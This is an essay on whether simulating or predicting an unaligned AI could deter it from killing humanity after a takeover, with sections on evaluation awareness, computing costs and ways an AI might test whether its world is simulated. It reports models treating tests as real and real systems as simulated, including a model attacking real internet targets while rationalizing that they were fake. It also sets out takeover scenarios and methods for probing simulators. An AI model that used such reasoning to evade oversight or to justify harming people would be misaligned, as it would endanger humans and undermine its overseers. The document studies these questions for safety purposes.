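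According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic measurement of how well AI models can tell tests from real use was made by Joe Needham and colleagues in 2025. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The highest score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI agent carried out tasks with software tools.

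Li and colleagues ran a similar study with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. They chose the wording of the questions separately for each model because they found that wording that works well for one model can leave another scoring near chance. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three companies' model families, and Google's score rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

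A score of 0.89 still allows many mistakes, including mistakes about real use. Six models labeled real coding sessions as tests about half the time. All six also rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, apparently because of its writing style, which has no bearing on whether a session is real. GPT-5.4 classified certain benchmark transcripts as tests in more than 89% of cases when asked where they came from, but in at most 5% when asked about the motive behind the same transcripts.

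Li and colleagues treat these answers to a direct question as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly, which no one has checked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple statistical classifier could use it to separate test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

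System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, give rates at which models suspect a test without being prompted. In June 2026, Anthropic described these rates for Claude Mythos 5 as significant and noted that the model did not always voice its suspicions. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced them significantly more often than earlier models. As cheema noted, test awareness appeared to shape a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. All these transcripts came from tests, so the figures count only correct suspicions and cannot show how often a model would suspect a test in real use.

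OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows that comparison. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had GPT-6 Astra finish the work in an imitation of the original workspace. Another AI system generated the software tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original, real work was 0.76%.

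OpenAI also showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original and the imitation of each task side by side and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the imitation 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. An AI inside a simulation would have a harder task than this judge, because it has nothing to compare its surroundings with. But a final turn of coding work is short, and OpenAI copied everything before it from real life. A simulated takeover history would be far longer, and the simulator would have to invent much more of it.

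The results support Soares on one point, that more capable models tend to be better at recognizing tests. A young AI would be far more capable than any of these models, and it would probably see through any simulation today's developers could build. The scores are much weaker evidence about simulations built by a superintelligence, because benchmark questions often look like tests, and a simulated planet would not have to contain anything so recognizable.

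### Models that took the internet for a simulation

Some models have made the opposite mistake and treated a real environment as simulated for hours. In the misconfigured security exercises that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, two of the models had plenty of evidence that they were on the real internet but explained it away.

One was an unreleased research model. When its assigned target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens, or fragments of words, reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real. It decided it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. Anthropic then showed the same pieces of evidence one at a time to a separate copy of the model, which judged 66% of them to be signs of the real internet, compared with only 31% for the model during the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in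 a simulation.

The other was Claude Mythos 5. Separate copies judged 79% of what it had seen to be evidence of real systems, but during the exercise it clearly said the systems were real after only 1% of its actions. When real security companies' scanners reacted to software it had published, it mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

These models had the kinds of clue Soares described. The internet was far too large for anyone to have built as a test, and real organizations were responding to what the models did. His argument depends on an AI drawing the right conclusion from such clues, which these models did not do. The research model correctly identified a genuine security certificate, but gave more weight to a missing file and some replies that seemed to arrive too quickly.

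A young AI in base reality might be harder to keep in doubt than these models were. The models were told directly that they were in a simulation, which was true of most exercises they had seen and false here only because someone had made an error. Anthropic also found that this sort of biased reasoning is less common in its newer models.

Their conclusion was also convenient, because if the internet was simulated, they could go on with the task. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of replays that its actions might affect real systems. Some 180 actions later, it did so in only about 15%. When Anthropic edited the record at one point in the exercise to make the signs of reality plainer, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it kept acting against the target about as often as before. Only an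 explicit statement that the system was on the public internet made it give up its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

Anthropic could not establish whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It later decided that this claim was too strong to base on what the models said. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to admit possible harm in a note it thought nobody would read (27% against 13%). Anthropic also found possible signs of unexpressed doubts in measurements of the model's internal activity, but considered them weak evidence.

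For simulation deterrence, the bias is more worrying than the mistake. An AI that wants to turn the Earth into a factory would find it convenient to believe that it was in base reality, or that the simulators did not care about people. If it reasoned as these models did, it could come to believe either one despite evidence against it.

Matolcsi anticipated a simpler version of this problem, in which an AI refuses to give up a tangible planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. He guessed that an AI with that attitude could not carry out the complicated plot needed to take over the world. But he admitted that some people are very shrewd in politics yet would never take an argument about simulations seriously, and that an AI might be like them.

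Anthropic also found that the research model behaved better when its instructions let it end the exercise without penalty if something in its environment had failed. In replays from the point where the target shut down, the model gave up within four turns every time. In replays from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Anthropic's change removed a penalty for stopping, while Matolcsi's reward is an attempt to go further and make an AI better off if it spares people.

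## The case that prediction could replace simulation

In the discussion under Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), several critics argued that the aligned civilization would not need to convince an AI of anything, because it would not need to run the AI at all. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the idea of simulating an AI millions of times "mostly a distraction". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who agreed with most of the proposal, expected accurate prediction to be enough for many AIs. Soares thought that neither the simulations nor their number contributed anything to the proposal.

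### Paying on the strength of a prediction

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and does not care where they are. An aligned civilization could study the AI's design and work out whether it would spare its humans after a takeover. If it would, the civilization would turn ten planets into paperclips. The AI would never run there or see the planets. But if such predictions are accurate, an AI in base reality can infer from its own decision to spare or kill its humans whether a civilization like this has made the paperclips. Writers on the subject call this acausal trade, because the two sides make an exchange although neither can affect the other.

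Soares used an extreme case to show why the number of simulations would not matter to an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips. In his example, humanity keeps control in only one history in a billion, but simulates the takeover a trillion times in that history. An AI that counted copies of its situation would think it was a thousand times more likely to be in a simulation than in base reality. The paperclip AI would ignore that ratio and compare what it gives up in all the histories where it wins with what it receives in the few where humanity wins.

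Soares first concluded that the AI would refuse, but he had overlooked that Matolcsi asks for only one planet. After Greenblatt pointed this out, Soares agreed that the offer is worth something to the AI if humanity's share of histories, multiplied by the fraction of its universe that humanity gives the AI, exceeds the fraction of its own universe that the AI gives up. This condition does not depend on the number of simulations. In Greenblatt's example, the AI gives up less than a hundred-millionth of one universe and expects to gain a millionth of another.

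Matolcsi agrees that one prediction with a reward of ten million planets would influence an AI that maximizes expected resources as much as a million simulations that each offer ten planets.

### What the civilization would save

A simulation requires computing *M* for the AI's mind and *S* for its surroundings, in addition to the payment. Prediction would replace both with the computing needed to work out one decision. It could save the most on the surroundings, since no AI would be inside to inspect them. The prediction would need to account for fossils, markets and computer chips only as far as they affected the AI's choice, and none of the clues that Soares thought would expose a simulation could expose a prediction.

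The civilization would also have no simulated people to compensate. Greenblatt suggested that prediction might avoid the moral problem of creating AIs that can suffer. If so, it would also let Matolcsi's scheme cover permanently miserable AIs, because the civilization could predict such an AI and reward its restraint without creating one.

Prediction would hardly change the total resources the plan needs, because the payments would remain, and on Bostrom's figures they are far larger than the computing. Prediction matters much more if those figures are badly wrong about the computing needed to simulate the surroundings, or if no practical simulation could fool a young AI, because it might then make the plan work when simulation could not.

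In addition to predicting one AI's decision, the civilization would need to know what misaligned AIs tend to want, because paperclips are worthless to an AI that wants something else. Matolcsi expects the civilization to learn this by simulating how societies create AIs and sampling the results. Those simulations would not have to convince anyone, but they would use some of the computing power that prediction was supposed to save.

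Soares initially thought it might be hopeless to predict which AIs really arise. He argued that a distant civilization could not identify them without simulating much of the universe's history since the big bang. He compared the problem to describing a gas that expanded through a box long ago. It is easy to list plausible positions for the particles, but finding the actual ones requires following the gas from the start. Payments for AIs that never existed would be wasted, and each bit of remaining uncertainty would halve what reached the real ones.

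Soares withdrew this argument after a private discussion with Matolcsi. A real AI cannot tell whether it is one of the AIs that actually arise or one that simulators merely thought plausible, so it should accept the offer if the simulations are convincing and the AIs in them have roughly the same goals as real ones. But Soares still thought that simulators who could not fool an AI would get much less from it in a trade. A civilization that relied on prediction alone would at least have to predict the mix of AIs' goals correctly.

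Soares also suggested a trade that would require no simulation and little prediction. An expanding civilization might come across a planet where an AI had recently taken over. The civilization could offer the AI more resources in exchange for its makers than the AI had used to keep them. An AI that expected such an offer would have a reason to preserve its makers, though it might store copies of them instead of leaving them alive on their planet. Matolcsi still wanted to run some simulations, because an AI might eventually discover that no friendly civilization was within reach.

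### Whether anyone can predict an AI without running it

*The Reverse Basilisk*, by Dunning K., describes an AI that escapes from a test and wonders whether the world outside is another test. One commenter replied that anyone capable of building such a world wouldn't need to, because a sufficiently good programmer could learn everything worth knowing about an AI by reading its code, much as a mathematician with a formal proof has no need to check examples. The commenter added that the AI would realize this and give little weight to the possibility that it was in a simulation.

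Other commenters objected that the only way to find out what some programs do is to run them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method can predict its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. The orbit of a single planet around a star, by contrast, is reducible, because a formula can give the planet's position a million years from now without calculating its positions in between.

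Whether a shortcut exists can depend on what the predictor knows. Cryptographers have designed puzzles that require squaring a number perhaps billions of times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by another large number. Nobody knows a general way to skip the steps without the divisor's prime factors, but anyone who knows those factors can get the answer almost immediately. Similarly, an AI's makers might see no way to predict its decision without simulating it, but a civilization that understood how the AI's mind worked might see one.

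One objection to the commenter on Dunning K.'s post was Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular thing. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the civilization doesn't have to understand every possible program, and if the AI must decide by some deadline, the civilization can run the AI until then. The difficulty is the amount of computing this takes, and a related theorem about computing time rules out any general method that predicts every program's answer much faster than running the program.

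The commenter replied that good programmers avoid writing programs they cannot analyse. That is a good reason to think a superintelligence would understand an AI it had designed itself, but the AIs in question come from other, less careful societies. Another commenter pointed out that writing a program together with a proof of what it does is very different from proving something about someone else's program, and the first commenter agreed.

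Prediction is often easier when the answer is only a yes or no. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without foreseeing every move, because almost every way the game could go ends in the same result. Similarly, if an AI stands to gain far more by sparing people than by killing them, most ways it could reason might lead to the same decision, and a rough model could be enough to predict it. The civilization could even reduce the computing it needs by offering the AI more planets until the decision was obvious.

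A yes-or-no answer can still be very hard to predict if it depends on details. An AI might base its decision on a long calculation of humanity's chance of solving alignment, where a small difference in the result could change the decision. It could also deliberately tie its decision to a calculation that nobody can shorten. But an AI that wants a reward has a reason not to do this, because the civilization can only reward decisions it can predict.

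Even without a shortcut through the AI's reasoning, the civilization might only have to reproduce that reasoning, which is the *M* in the formula. For a young AI, this would take a planetary computer almost no time. A more serious difficulty would arise if the AI's decision depended closely on how the takeover went, such as which rivals it faced, who resisted, and what it learned on the way. The civilization would then have to compute much of the AI's surroundings too, though only in enough detail to predict the decision correctly.

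Matolcsi thought it about 50% likely that learning what AIs want and which of them spare people would require some kind of simulation. He also doubted that anyone could accurately predict a complex mind without creating something that has experiences. A prediction that detailed would be a simulation from the AI's point of view, and an AI in base reality could reasonably wonder whether it was inside one.

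### Decisions during the takeover

Greenblatt raised a problem with his own view. Sparing people hinders an AI most during the takeover and just after it, when the AI may still be poor at predicting what distant civilizations would do.

Trade by prediction requires some understanding on both sides. The civilization rewards the AI for holding back because the prospect of a reward affects the AI's choice. A young AI that cannot work out what the civilization would do cannot base its choice on it. A civilization that predicts this AI accurately will see that a reward would change nothing, and so will not give one. The AI may be able to guess this, which leaves it with no reason to hold back. A mature AI could work out what the civilization would do, but the people might be dead by then.

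Another commenter suggested that the AI could keep people alive until it was clever enough to judge the trade, then kill them if the trade turned out to be worthless. Greenblatt replied that most of the expected burden of keeping people alive comes before that point. An AI in a hurry could reduce the burden by killing everyone and keeping scans of their brains, which is not what people want. He estimated that giving the AI about a ten-millionth of the civilization's resources might be enough to protect people once it had nearly complete control. Getting it to change how it took over would require much more, especially if it was racing other AIs.

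Greenblatt thought a binding promise by humanity might help, since the AI could then read the terms instead of deducing them. But the cryptographer Wei Dai saw no way for people today to bind their descendants after superintelligence arrives.

Simulation requires less reasoning from a young AI than prediction does. The simulators watch what it does and reward it afterwards, so it need not work out whether a distant predictor has modelled it correctly. It only has to believe that such simulations are reasonably common and guess what their makers want. However, it would still give up just as much by showing restraint. Matolcsi conceded that an AI might use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of winning, because losing part of a ten-planet reward would matter much less to it than losing the race.

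### Which AIs would have to be simulated

Matolcsi's main reply was that his critics were too confident about how the first AI to take over would reason. It might consider only what its own actions cause, as he thought many people do. Such an AI would see a reward based on a prediction as already settled, so it would not spare people to get it. It would change its behaviour only if it thought it might be in a simulation, where sparing people would cause the reward. Habryka doubted that people reason this way and pointed to how they respond to threats.

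An AI that considers only what it causes does not necessarily need many simulations to be deterred. If it wants as many resources as possible and thinks there is one simulation for every real takeover, an even chance of ten million planets is worth far more to it than one planet. The number of simulations matters more when a larger reward is no use to the AI. Nelson's rogue AI, which wants only to finish one calculation, would gain nothing from ten million planets. It would care how likely it was to be in a simulation that would let it finish. An AI that reasoned more loosely might also dismiss an unlikely reward of any size, as many people would.

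Greenblatt doubted that AIs which respond to simulations would be worth bargaining with. If humanity could sway such an AI by simulating it, others could too, and the AI might give away everything it had. Humanity would do better to deal with whoever ended up with the AI's resources. Matolcsi answered that human descendants would probably be the first simulators the AI thought of, so it might protect people before considering anyone else's offer.

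The computing needed for convincing simulations therefore matters mainly for AIs that discount rewards they cannot cause, AIs with limited goals, and young AIs that cannot yet reason about distant predictors. For an AI that maximizes expected resources and understands the trade, simulation adds to the computing needed only if nobody can predict the AI's decision with less. An AI that ignores every offer from outside its world will not respond to either method. A civilization that predicts well could work out which kind of AI it was dealing with and simulate only the AIs that nothing else would influence.

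## Whether simulators need more computing power than the AI they simulate

To simulate an AI, a civilization has to run the AI's computations and also simulate its surroundings. It seems to follow that the simulators need more computing power than the AI, and that an AI could defeat the deterrent by using more than any simulators could supply. Gwern raised a version of this objection in 2007, as Nelson reported under *Things that could go wrong*.

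Nelson considered deterring the AI from testing whether its universe had a limit, or faking the results of such tests, but he did not mention that the simulators could also carry out the calculations. He also did not estimate the resources the simulators would need, though he listed them as a possible reason for failure in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*.

Gwern's *Simulation Inferences* makes the general argument that a universe must be larger than any universe simulated within it. If the simulated universe takes *n* units of space and time to represent, the outer universe must have at least *n* + 1, because it contains the simulated one and something else. Simulated beings who measure the size of their own universe therefore have a lower limit on the size of the one outside.

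Gwern called this a very weak way to learn anything, because the limit depends on how much the simulators choose to simulate. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer stores about 10^31 bits. If the simulators tracked all 10^86 particles in the observable universe, at a megabyte each, they would need nearly 10^62 kilograms of such computers, which is hundreds of millions of times the ordinary matter in the observable universe. The essay's figure of 10^55 seems to leave out the megabyte. A piece of Lloyd's computer much smaller than an atom would be fast enough to simulate a single human mind, at 10^17 operations per second.

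But that tiny piece would hold less than a hundredth of a bit, so it could not store a mind. Gwern also quotes an estimate that the human cortex can store about 10^13 bits, which would need a piece roughly the size of a virus. The answer may differ greatly depending on whether "computing power" means speed or memory.

### Operations, memory and speed

The claim that simulators need more computing power than the AI could mean that they must perform more operations in total, have more memory, or run faster. It is roughly true of total operations and memory but false of speed.

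The argument about memory rests on counting states. A memory of *n* bits can be in 2^*n* states, so if the simulators used fewer than *n* bits to represent it, at least two states would have the same representation and the simulators could not tell which one to continue from. They also need some memory to keep track of the simulation itself, which accounts for Gwern's extra unit.

This assumes that the AI's memory could contain anything. Real memories are full of repetition, which simulators could compress. An AI might try to prevent this by filling its memory with random digits, but the digits would have to come from somewhere in the simulated world. If the simulators had produced them with a short program, they could store the program instead of the digits and rerun it whenever the AI looked.

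Shortcuts can also reduce the number of operations. Gwern's example is Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. A simple program updates every cell at every step. Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm instead stores what happened to each block of cells and reuses the result when the same block appears again. With enough repetition, it can jump far ahead without computing the steps in between. But a mind that keeps learning is unlikely to repeat itself as exactly, and no general method can shorten every program. It is safest to assume that the simulators need at least one operation for each one the AI performs.

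Simulators might need much more computing power than the AI they simulate. In the notes to his essay, Gwern compares programs that let modern computers imitate old game consoles. An early imitation of Nintendo's NES ran on a 25-megahertz processor, but it was somewhat inaccurate and people had to modify the games. A much more accurate one needs 1,600 megahertz. A 3,000-megahertz processor imitating the 1972 game *Pong* transistor by transistor manages at most ten frames per second, a fifth of the rate of a 50-hertz television. Simulators could avoid most of this overhead by running the AI's program directly on their own hardware and working out what the AI's chips were doing only if the AI examined them.

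The simulators' computer doesn't need to be as fast as the AI, because they can slow the AI's clock as easily as they can pause it. A computer a thousand times slower can still simulate a year of the AI's operation in a thousand years.

Running a simulation for longer does not help if the AI's memory is too large to store, and no civilization can run one forever. A faithful simulation is therefore limited by how much the simulators can store at once and how many operations they can perform before their energy runs out.

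### Simulations inside simulations

Gwern suggests running simulations of our own as one way to test for a limit. The simulators would have difficulty finding shortcuts through several layers of software, each imitating a different computer. Gwern counts at least five or six layers in an example that begins with a simulated processor and ends with a program interpreting another programming language.

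But an inner simulation cannot perform more computation than the outer one. Suppose every civilization spends a fraction *q* of its operations on simulations, and nobody finds a shortcut. The first simulated civilization then gets at most *q* of base reality's operations, the one inside it at most *q*², and the next at most *q*³. At Nelson's ceiling of a hundred-thousandth, the second level gets at most a ten-billionth of base reality's operations. Overhead reduces these figures further, and running the simulations more slowly does not increase them, because they are totals of operations, not speeds.

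Shortcuts like Hashlife could help for a few levels if the inner worlds were repetitive enough, but they could not keep an endless series of worlds equally rich.

Every operation inside the simulated AI's own simulations is also an operation on that AI's computers, so the simulators have already counted it. Letting simulated societies run simulations therefore doesn't provide extra takeover histories without the computing needed to produce them. It also doesn't make the total computing grow out of control. An AI that uses half its computing for simulations takes no more computing to simulate than one that uses the same amount to design probes, unless the simulators lose some shortcuts.

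### A young AI and a mature AI

The number of operations the simulators must match depends on how far the AI has expanded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so these chips together could perform about 4 × 10^22. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the peak rates in manufacturers' specifications, which chips may not reach in practice.

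Suppose a young AI seized every one of these chips and ran them for ten years before committing to spare people. Ten years is about 3.2 × 10^8 seconds, so it would perform 1.3 × 10^31 operations. The planetary computer, at 10^42 operations per second, could perform that many in 13 trillionths of a second. Even if simulating each of the AI's operations took a million operations, the simulators would finish in 13 millionths of a second.

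Memory would not be an obstacle either. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 20.2 million of them would hold about 10^19 bits. Simulators could store this in less than a milligram of carbon at the density Lloyd considered, one bit per atomic nucleus.

An AI that had taken over the world would probably build more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the AI kept up that rate for ten years, it would end with about 14,000 times its initial computing power. It would have performed about 1.9 × 10^34 operations, more than 60% of them in the final year, so ending the simulation a year earlier would cut the work by more than half.

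At the same rate of growth, the AI would match the planetary computer in about 47 years. A superintelligent AI might do so much sooner. By then it would be on its way to becoming a mature AI, which uses the energy of at least one star.

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, gives a rough estimate of how much computing a star can support. The limit is *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 joules, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 joules per second is enough to erase 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second. If one operation requires a thousand erasures, an AI using all of this energy could perform about 1.3 × 10^44 operations per second.

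| AI running for ten years | Operations per second at the end | Total operations | Time on one planetary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold through 2025 | 4 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^31 | 13 trillionths of a second |
| The same chips, growing 2.6-fold a year | 6 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^34 | 19 billionths of a second |
| The Sun's whole output at Landauer's limit | 1.3 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^52 | 1,300 years |

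A civilization could still simulate the mature AI. About 130 planetary computers could run it at full speed, or a single one could run it more slowly. But if the simulators lived under the same physical laws and computed as efficiently as the AI, simulating ten years of its life would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in ten years. By the same calculation, simulating ten years of a young AI running on today's chips would take about ten gigawatt-hours, which a large nuclear reactor produces in ten hours.

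The AI could do more computation with the Sun's energy by running at a lower temperature. Erasing a bit at 30 kelvin would take a tenth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin. But the AI would need 10,000 times as much surface to radiate the same heat, and even at 300 kelvin it would have to surround the Sun with a shell larger than the orbit of Mars. It might also find ways to compute while erasing fewer bits. Simulators with the same physics could use the same methods, so these wouldn't give the AI an advantage over them.

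The need for more computing power than the AI is a serious objection only if the simulators must simulate the AI after it has expanded. To simulate a mature AI that had turned several planets into memory, they would need planets of memory too, even if they ran the simulation slowly. If it had spread across a galaxy, they would need a galaxy's resources for one run. Over ten years, a young AI might use a billion-trillionth as many operations as a mature one.

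Simulators also have a safety reason to stop early. Nelson's 2012 list includes the risk that a simulated AI would escape and cause a catastrophe for the civilization running it. An AI with a star's worth of computing power would presumably be much harder to contain than one with a single planet's computers.

### An AI that cannot represent a larger computer

The simulators' enormous advantage over a young AI could cause a different problem. AIXI, the ideal agent in Nelson's coin puzzle, needs unlimited computing power. Hutter therefore defined a version called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* and runs each for at most *t* steps per decision.

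In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, Nelson noted that AIXI*tl* cannot act constructively when it knows of computers at least as powerful as itself. Most futures that go well for humanity would contain such computers. AIXI*tl* would therefore struggle to conceive of many of the civilizations meant to deter it.

If the rogue AI in Nelson's puzzle were of this kind, the puzzle's solution might fail. Alice's promise works only if the AI takes seriously the possibility that a friendly AI is running it, and the friendly AI would need a larger computer to run it. Giving the simulators more resources would not help, because that would put them even further beyond what the AI could represent.

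AIXI*tl* could still consider a short rule such as "harming people stops the reward", because the rule does not describe the computer that enforces it. But without some idea of who the simulators were and what they wanted, it would have little reason to expect this rule rather than its opposite.

Most minds can reason about computations they could not carry out themselves. A taxpayer who could never do all the tax office's calculations can still expect a fine for cheating, and present-day language models can discuss planet-sized computers without being able to simulate one. Nelson's examples of minds that could not conceive of being in a simulation, or would not accept it, were AIXI*tl* and people, who habitually ignore simulation arguments. He suspected many other powerful minds might share this habit.

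### Factoring a large number

Soares proposed ways for an AI to check whether its world had as much computing power as it seemed to. One was to factor a large number, which means finding the primes that multiply to make it. If the number is the product of two very large primes, finding them can take an enormous amount of computing, but checking the answer takes a single multiplication.

Soares was thinking of an AI whose developers had altered its mind so that it believed it had far more computing power than it did. The AI would try to factor a large number using this supposed computing power. It would then make many of its other thoughts and actions depend on the answer, so that they would work if the factors were right and fail in many places if they were wrong. The developers would have to find and repair every failure. He thought they would have no chance if the AI learned to think using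 homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them.

This is a good way to catch simulators who only pretend that the AI's computers exist, but it does not catch simulators who actually run the AI's computations. If the AI uses 10^30 operations to factor a number, these simulators perform the same operations and the AI gets the right answer. The AI can make them perform more operations only by performing more itself.

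A factoring record from 2026 shows how little a young AI could demand in this way. On 3 September, the engineer Eric Lu factored the 260-digit RSA-260, one of the challenge numbers that the company RSA Security published to test RSA, an encryption scheme that would be insecure if factoring were easy. Gudipati (2026) noted in *50286...78379 (130-digits)* that this broke a record that had stood since February 2020. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the earlier record by factoring the 250-digit RSA-250, told Scientific American for *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he would expect RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computing.

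RSA-260 has 862 bits. According to *New RSA number factored*, breaking a key of that size is about as hard as guessing a 74-bit key, which has 2 × 10^22 possible values. If each guess took only one operation, all the AI chips sold through 2025 could try every value in half a second. The 2,048-bit keys in common use are usually rated as hard to break as a 112-bit key, which has 5 × 10^33 possible values. The same chips would need about 4,000 years to try them all, while the planetary computer would need five billionths of a second. In practice, each guess takes many operations and AI chips are not designed for this work, but neither fact reduces the simulators' advantage over the AI.

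The AI would also have to choose its number carefully. RSA's challenge numbers would be a poor choice because, in a simulated world, the simulators might have made them and already know their factors, so they could give the AI the right answer without doing the computation. News that someone else had factored a number would not prove that a large computation had taken place either. Scientific American reported that Lu gave few details of his method, apart from a possibly joking claim to have used "good old paper and pencil". Anyone could confirm his answer by division, but that would show only that someone knew the factor.

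If the AI made a number by multiplying two primes, simulators who could read its memory would know the primes too. The AI would instead have to pick a large number at random and hope it had no small factors that made it easy to factor.

A quantum computer would give the AI an advantage over simulators who had only ordinary computers, because it could factor large numbers in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Standard ratings treat breaking a 15,360-bit RSA key as about as hard as trying every possible 256-bit value, of which there are about 10^77. At one operation per value, the planetary computer would take more than 10^27 years. For a quantum computer, going from a 2,048-bit key to a 15,360-bit key would multiply the work by only a few hundred. Simulators who wanted to fool an AI with a large quantum computer would probably need one of their own. They could presumably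 build it if physics outside the simulation were like physics inside.

Gwern suggested some tests that could run forever. An AI could search for a counterexample to the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Or it could run every possible program by running one step of the first program, then one step of each of the first two, then one of each of the first three, and so on, so that a program that never stops doesn't hold up the others. Simulators would have trouble finding a shortcut because they would need to know what every program does.

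Such tests would eventually exhaust any simulator with limited resources. But they use up the AI's resources at the same rate, and they break Matolcsi's rule against probing. Gwern worried that the simulators might shut down a world that used too many resources, as an operating system stops a program when memory runs out.

Gwern also argued that the further people push the limit without disaster, the more confident they should be that they are not in a simulation. For a young AI, the gain in confidence could be small. Suppose it thinks the simulators' limit is equally likely to fall within any of the twenty powers of ten between 10^23 and 10^43 operations per second. Each tenfold increase in its computing power then rules out only one in twenty of its possible simulators, provided it has ruled out a slowed clock.

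### Watching turbulent air

Soares's other test would use physical experiments instead of a computer. He thought that experiments on fluid flow, for example, could show an AI that reality had far more computing power than the AI itself. In turbulent air, large swirls break up into smaller ones until viscosity smooths them out at a scale of roughly a millimetre. Simulators might have to track every cubic millimetre of air to reproduce the motion faithfully.

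The AI could only check whether the air obeyed the laws of physics from one moment to the next. It would need sensors throughout the air it was testing and enough computing power to recalculate each small step. It could not check the flow by forecasting it, because tiny measurement errors would grow until the forecast was useless for telling the correct flow from another that obeyed the same laws.

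Suppose that updating one cubic millimetre of air takes a thousand operations and must be done 10,000 times per second. An AI using all the AI chips sold through 2025 could then check a cube of air about 160 metres on each side, if it could fill the cube with sensors without disturbing the flow. Simulators would need about the same number of operations to produce the air in the cube, so, as with factoring, the AI could check only about as much as it could compute.

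Soares is right that nature appears to do much more than this. The atmosphere contains about 5 × 10^18 cubic metres of air. On the same assumptions, computing all of it down to the millimetre would take 5 × 10^34 operations per second, about a trillion times what the AI's chips can do. No developer alive today could do this, but the aligned civilization could, because one planetary computer could calculate ten years of the whole atmosphere in about 16 seconds.

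The atmosphere, however, contains about 10^44 molecules, each of which collides with others billions of times a second. Even at one operation per collision, the planetary computer would need about 20,000 years to simulate one second of the atmosphere molecule by molecule. An AI can study individual molecules in a laboratory, but it could not build an instrument that tracked more than a minute fraction of those in the atmosphere. Whether simulators would have enough computing power for a convincing atmosphere therefore depends mostly on whether they can leave out what the AI cannot measure.

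## What partial and coarse simulations save

A simulation that left nothing out would need more computing power than our physical laws allow. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025), an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, calculated what it would take to simulate the universe, the Earth, and a low-resolution Earth. He ruled out all three for simulators whose universe has the same physical laws as ours. Critics reply that nobody would build a simulation that way.

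### A simulation with nothing left out

Vazza started from the Bekenstein bound, a result from black hole physics that limits how much information a region of space can hold. For a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E*, the limit is 2π*ER*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. He then used Landauer's limit to calculate the least energy needed to write that many bits once on a computer at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation left over from the big bang.

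| Simulation | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy to write them once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10^−35 metres | 3.5 × 10^124 | 3 × 10^30 times all the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10^−35 metres | 9.8 × 10^74 | The mass of 140,000 suns, turned into energy |
| Low-resolution Earth | 1.2 × 10^−23 metres | 1.65 × 10^51 | Two minutes of the sun's output |

The smallest detail in the first two cases is the Planck length, far below anything people can measure. In the third, Vazza asked how coarse a simulated Earth could be without contradicting past experiments. Particle colliders probe finer scales than anything else people have built, but only in a few tunnels, and cosmic rays probe only the air. Neutrinos pass through the whole planet because they hardly interact with matter, and detectors have recorded some with energies of about 10^17 electronvolts. A particle's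 wavelength shrinks as its energy rises, and Vazza took the wavelength of these neutrinos as the coarsest grain the simulation could have.

Storing the low-resolution Earth would be possible, but running it would not. Light crosses the smallest detail in 4.1 × 10^−32 seconds, so the computer would have to update every bit about 2.4 × 10^31 times for each simulated second. Vazza chose the fastest computer that physics permits, a black hole just big enough to hold the data, about a nanometre in radius. It would need between 1.3 million and 100 million years to simulate one second, depending on its temperature. (He gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but his 4.2 × 10^13 seconds come to 1.3 million.)

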